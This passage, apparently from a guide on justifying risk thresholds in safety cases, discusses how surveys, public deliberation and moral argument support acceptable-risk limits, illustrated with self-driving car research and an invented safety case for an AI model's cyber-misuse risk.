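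An author could easily confuse the two comparisons. According to Insurance Journal (2018), the Chinese survey's researchers proposed calling self-driving cars tolerable if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers, which would cut current deaths by 75–80%. In China, an 80% cut would leave about 38 deaths per million people a year, 75 times the rate that half the respondents would accept. This proposal does not necessarily contradict the survey, because the researchers used "tolerable" in a sense like HSE's, which is weaker than "acceptable", but an author who cited the survey to show that the public finds this level *acceptable* would be contradicting its results.

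The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians surveyed expect advanced AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. The university puts the risk of death from flying at 1 in 30 million per flight. It says that expert assessments of the risk from AI are at least 4,000 times higher, and that AI experts' assessments are 30,000 times higher, which works out to 1 in 1,000.

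If AI were compared with a year of ten flights instead of a single flight, that gap would be ten times smaller. It would still be very large, so the survey is evidence against any claim that Australians already accept the risk the experts describe. The survey is weaker evidence for a particular limit, because people can expect AI to be as safe as flying without having considered what they would give up for that safety.

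Noetel (2026), one of the researchers, adds that nine in ten respondents would trust AI more with safeguards such as mandatory testing and independent audits. This finding could support a claim about how a company should check its models, but not a claim about how much remaining risk is acceptable.

### From a survey result to a limit

Suppose a survey finds that most people accept a yearly risk of one in a million from a plant. To conclude that imposing this risk is acceptable, an author also needs the premise that a risk is acceptable to impose if most people accept it. Somebody might reject that premise because the people who accept a risk may not be the ones who would bear it. For example, of 1,000 people surveyed, the 900 who live across town might all accept the risk, while the 100 who live beside the plant all reject it.

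The author also has to choose what share of respondents must find a death rate acceptable. Liu and colleagues calculated acceptable death rates for shares from 30% to 80%, but their data don't show which share should decide the limit. Requiring a larger share lowers the limit.

Even unanimous survey answers might not settle the matter. Studies find that people demand more safety from technologies they dread. Fischhoff calls it "a matter of regulatory philosophy" whether the government should impose stricter standards for that reason. Two officials could accept all the survey results and still disagree. One might think that dread makes people's lives worse and that they deserve something in return, while the other might think that a company is responsible for the danger it creates but not for how people feel about it.

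An author should therefore write the further premise as a separate goal and word it so that people are likely to accept it. For example, "A limit is acceptable if a large majority of each exposed group accepts it after learning about the risk" is easier to defend than a premise that requires only a simple majority of everyone surveyed.

The survey need not be very precise. As Fischhoff points out, if every trade-off in the range people might plausibly accept leads to the same decision, it is enough to know that their views lie within that range.

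### Deliberation with the people affected

People stopped in a shopping mall have little time to think about death rates. Fischhoff prefers something like a jury, in which a random sample of citizens gets help understanding the issues and working out what they think. This means hearing from fewer people, but their opinions are better thought out.

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes a similar exercise. In six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, 84 people questioned experts, sorted driving scenarios and discussed whether "careful and competent" was a good standard for self-driving vehicles. The share of survey respondents who considered it a reasonable benchmark rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards. The share who were unsure fell from 44.8% to 16.7%, while those who said no fell only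 from 17.2% to 10.7%.

Many participants came to support the phrase, but they did not agree on what it meant. Some thought it should describe the top 5% of drivers, while one thought half of all drivers already met it. A company therefore could not cite the 72.6% as support for a particular crash rate.

The organizers may also have increased support for the benchmark by showing participants a graph that placed careful and competent driving above average driving. Participants accepted the benchmark only once they understood this ranking, and the researchers acknowledge that the phrase might have received less support without the comparison. Deliberation requires explaining the standard, but an author who cites the outcome should keep the materials so that a reviewer can check how the organizers described the choice.

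Drivers and non-drivers met in separate workshops, which revealed a disagreement that a single average would have hidden. Most of the drivers thought that most British drivers were careful and competent. None of the non-drivers in Leicester agreed, and they described feeling unsafe near traffic. The researchers stress that their sample was not representative, so it can't establish how common either view is. The disagreement still shows that a safety case for self-driving vehicles should consider people outside the car separately.

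Deliberation also produces reasons an author can use. The participants wanted the government rather than the industry to set the standard, because they distrusted companies with a commercial interest in the answer. Of the 84 participants, 35 said they would most trust independent certification or audits as evidence of safety.

In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021) argue that an ethical assurance case needs participation to have moral legitimacy. If they are right, a company that sets a sensible limit without consulting anyone has still done something wrong. Participation is not enough to justify a limit, though, because people can still agree on a bad one in a well-run meeting.

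### Moral argument and counterexamples

An author can also support a limit with a moral principle, and test the principle by looking for cases in which it gives the wrong answer. Reflective equilibrium, which PRAISE uses, includes this kind of testing. Fischhoff's proposal for judging technologies shows how a principle can improve under it:

1. **A technology is acceptable if its total benefits exceed its total risks.** Suppose a landfill takes hazardous waste from a wide area. Thousands of people gain a little, while the few who live beside it are miserable. The principle could approve the landfill without giving the neighbors anything.
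2. **A technology is acceptable if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society.** This protects the neighbors, but it also gives each person a veto. Someone who knows this could demand most of the profits, and someone who is terrified of tiny risks could block almost anything.
3. **A technology is acceptable if its consequences are acceptable to every member of society, judged by reasonable attitudes to risk.** This keeps the protection for the neighbors without letting extreme demands decide the outcome.

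The same method can test a numerical limit. Suppose a regulator allows a one-in-a-million risk for anyone who lives at a plant's boundary. Fischhoff contrasts a middle-aged worker, who chose to live there for the cheap housing and short commute, with a child whose parents could not afford to move when the plant arrived. If the child seems owed more protection than the worker, a defense of the limit that mentions only the size of the risk is incomplete.

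Counterexamples cannot prove that the surviving principle is right. Someone who cares only about total well-being might accept the verdict on the landfill and keep the first principle. The third principle also depends on what counts as a "reasonable" attitude. Fischhoff suggests excluding the most and least cautious people, but somebody has to choose the cutoffs.

Even so, the test forces anyone who defends the first principle to say openly that the neighbors' misery is acceptable.

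### A constructed example, before and after

The following fragment and all its figures are invented. An AI company wants to release a model, M, that criminals could use in cyberattacks. Unlike the cyber inability template, the company's safety case states its limit in money.

**Before**

- **G1 (goal):** Model M poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
- **C1 (context, attached to G1):** Unacceptable cyber risk: more than $100 million of expected added damage a year.
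- **G2 (goal, supports G1):** The upper estimate of M's expected added damage is $40 million a year.
- **Sn1 (solution, supports G2):** Damage forecast.

The model passes because $40 million is less than $100 million. If the limit in C1 were $10 million, the model would fail with the same forecast, and the company would have to cut the upper estimate by at least three quarters before release. The fragment includes no reason for choosing $100 million over $10 million.

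Suppose a small-business association has asked for the $10 million limit and no public body has set one. The limit should then become a goal, based on the four questions in the previous section. The table lists every element of the new version.

**After**

| Element | Wording | Linked to | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Model M poses no unacceptable risk of financial loss from cyberattacks | Top goal | S1 |
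| C1 | Model M: version 1, as sold through the company's own service | G1 | None needed |
| C2 | Expected added damage: average yearly financial losses from cyberattacks, minus those expected without M | G1 | None needed |
| C3 | Upper estimate: a figure that the forecasters give a 5% chance of being too low | G1 | None needed |
| S1 | Argument by comparing estimated damage with a limit | G1 | G2, G3 |
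| G2 | The upper estimate of M's expected added damage is $40 million a year | S1 | Sn1 |
| G3 | M's risk is acceptable if this upper estimate is at most $100 million a year | S1 | G4 to G11 |
| C4 | Events that reopen G3: list R | G3 | None needed |
| G4 | The company set the limit before anyone tested M | G3 | Sn2 |
| G5 | The company was entitled to set the limit for the people exposed | G3 | **Undeveloped:** for a regulator |
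| G6 | At most a tenth of the losses would fall on individuals | G3 | Sn3 |
| G7 | No group could reasonably object to its share of the losses | G3 | **Undeveloped:** for a panel of the groups exposed |
| G8 | The limit is below the yearly losses from criminal use of existing security-testing software | G3 | Sn4 |
| G9 | The people exposed accept those losses, in return for benefits no greater than M's | G3 | **Undeveloped:** for the same panel |
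| G10 | A 5% chance that the estimate is too low is small enough, given the harm an error could do | G3 | **Undeveloped:** for a regulator |
| G11 | A limit is acceptable if it meets the conditions in G4 to G10 | G3 | **Undeveloped:** for a regulator, after consultation |
| Sn1 | Damage forecast | G2 | Evidence |
| Sn2 | Dated minutes of the company's risk committee | G4 | Evidence |
| Sn3 | Forecast of losses by type of victim | G6 | Evidence |
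| Sn4 | Insurers' data on losses | G8 | Evidence |

The top goal is now narrower because C2 covers only financial loss. An attack that shuts down a hospital's computers might cost little and still kill patients, so a financial limit could not support the earlier claim of "no unacceptable cyber risk". The company would need a separate argument about deaths and injuries.

G4 and G5 cover **who set the limit**. The minutes can show when the company chose the limit, and therefore that it didn't adjust the limit to fit the test results, but not that the company was entitled to choose it. Participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which drew on 166 experts and a public consultation, generally agreed that multiple stakeholders should set thresholds. If they are right, G5 is probably false as written, and the company should ask a regulator to set or approve the limit.

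For **who bears the harm**, the forecast of losses by type of victim is only a start. A tenth of $40 million is $4 million, which could mean that 4,000 people lose $1,000 each. A bank might absorb the other $36 million more easily than some of those people could replace their savings. G7 therefore uses Porter and colleagues' test for ethical acceptability, which is whether anyone affected could reasonably object. A panel of possible victims could help answer that, as could a moral argument about what the company owes people who never use M.

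The **comparison with accepted risks** is also only partly supported. Insurers' data can show how much damage existing software does, but not that the victims accept it. G9 mentions benefits because, without that clause, a model that was no use to anybody could meet every condition in G4 to G10. A survey or deliberation could support G9 if the people exposed to the risk took part and were told what they would get in return.

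G10, on the confidence required, has no evidence beneath it because the forecast can't show how confident the company should be. If a regulator accepted only a 1% chance that the upper estimate was too low, that estimate would rise, perhaps above $100 million.

Someone could accept G4 to G10 and still think that no company may profit from a product that makes crime easier. That would be a real disagreement about values, so G11 is not the kind of extra premise that the Tortoise demanded from Achilles.

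The fragment has grown from four elements to 20, and five of its goals have no support. Until someone supports them, the company can claim only that the upper estimate of M's added financial damage is $40 million a year, which is below a limit the company set before testing. A regulator who prefers a limit of $10 million can see that the estimate is four times that.

### When to reopen the claim

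Even if all five goals gain support, that support can become out of date without any change to the model. List R, which C4 cites, should name the events that would require somebody to examine G3 again:

- A public body sets a different limit, or the company changes its own. This affects G4 and G5.
- The company sells M in a new country or to new kinds of user, or a new forecast puts more than a tenth of the losses on individuals. This affects G6 and G7.
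- An exposed group objects to the limit, or a new survey or deliberation finds that its members reject it. This affects G7 and G9.
- A government restricts the security-testing software in the comparison, which would suggest that people no longer accept the losses from it. This affects G8 and G9.
- An attack does a kind of damage that the forecasters had not considered. They would have to revise G2, and the regulator should reconsider how much confidence to require under G10.
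- M's benefits turn out to be much smaller than expected. This affects G9.

An event can also make the dispute less important. If better safeguards reduced the upper estimate to $8 million, M would pass under either limit, and the company could move the limit back to a context element.

Some changes happen too gradually for any single event to reveal them, so the list should also include a review date. The Automated Vehicles Act requires the government to assess every year how self-driving vehicles perform, including how well they meet the safety principles. That assessment could show that vehicles have become less safe, but it might miss a rise in public expectations if vehicles still met the principles. Expectations could also fall, as the workshop participants predicted they would demand less proof of safety once the vehicles became familiar. Whoever reviews G3 each year should therefore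 check whether the limit still matches what the public expects, as well as checking the losses.
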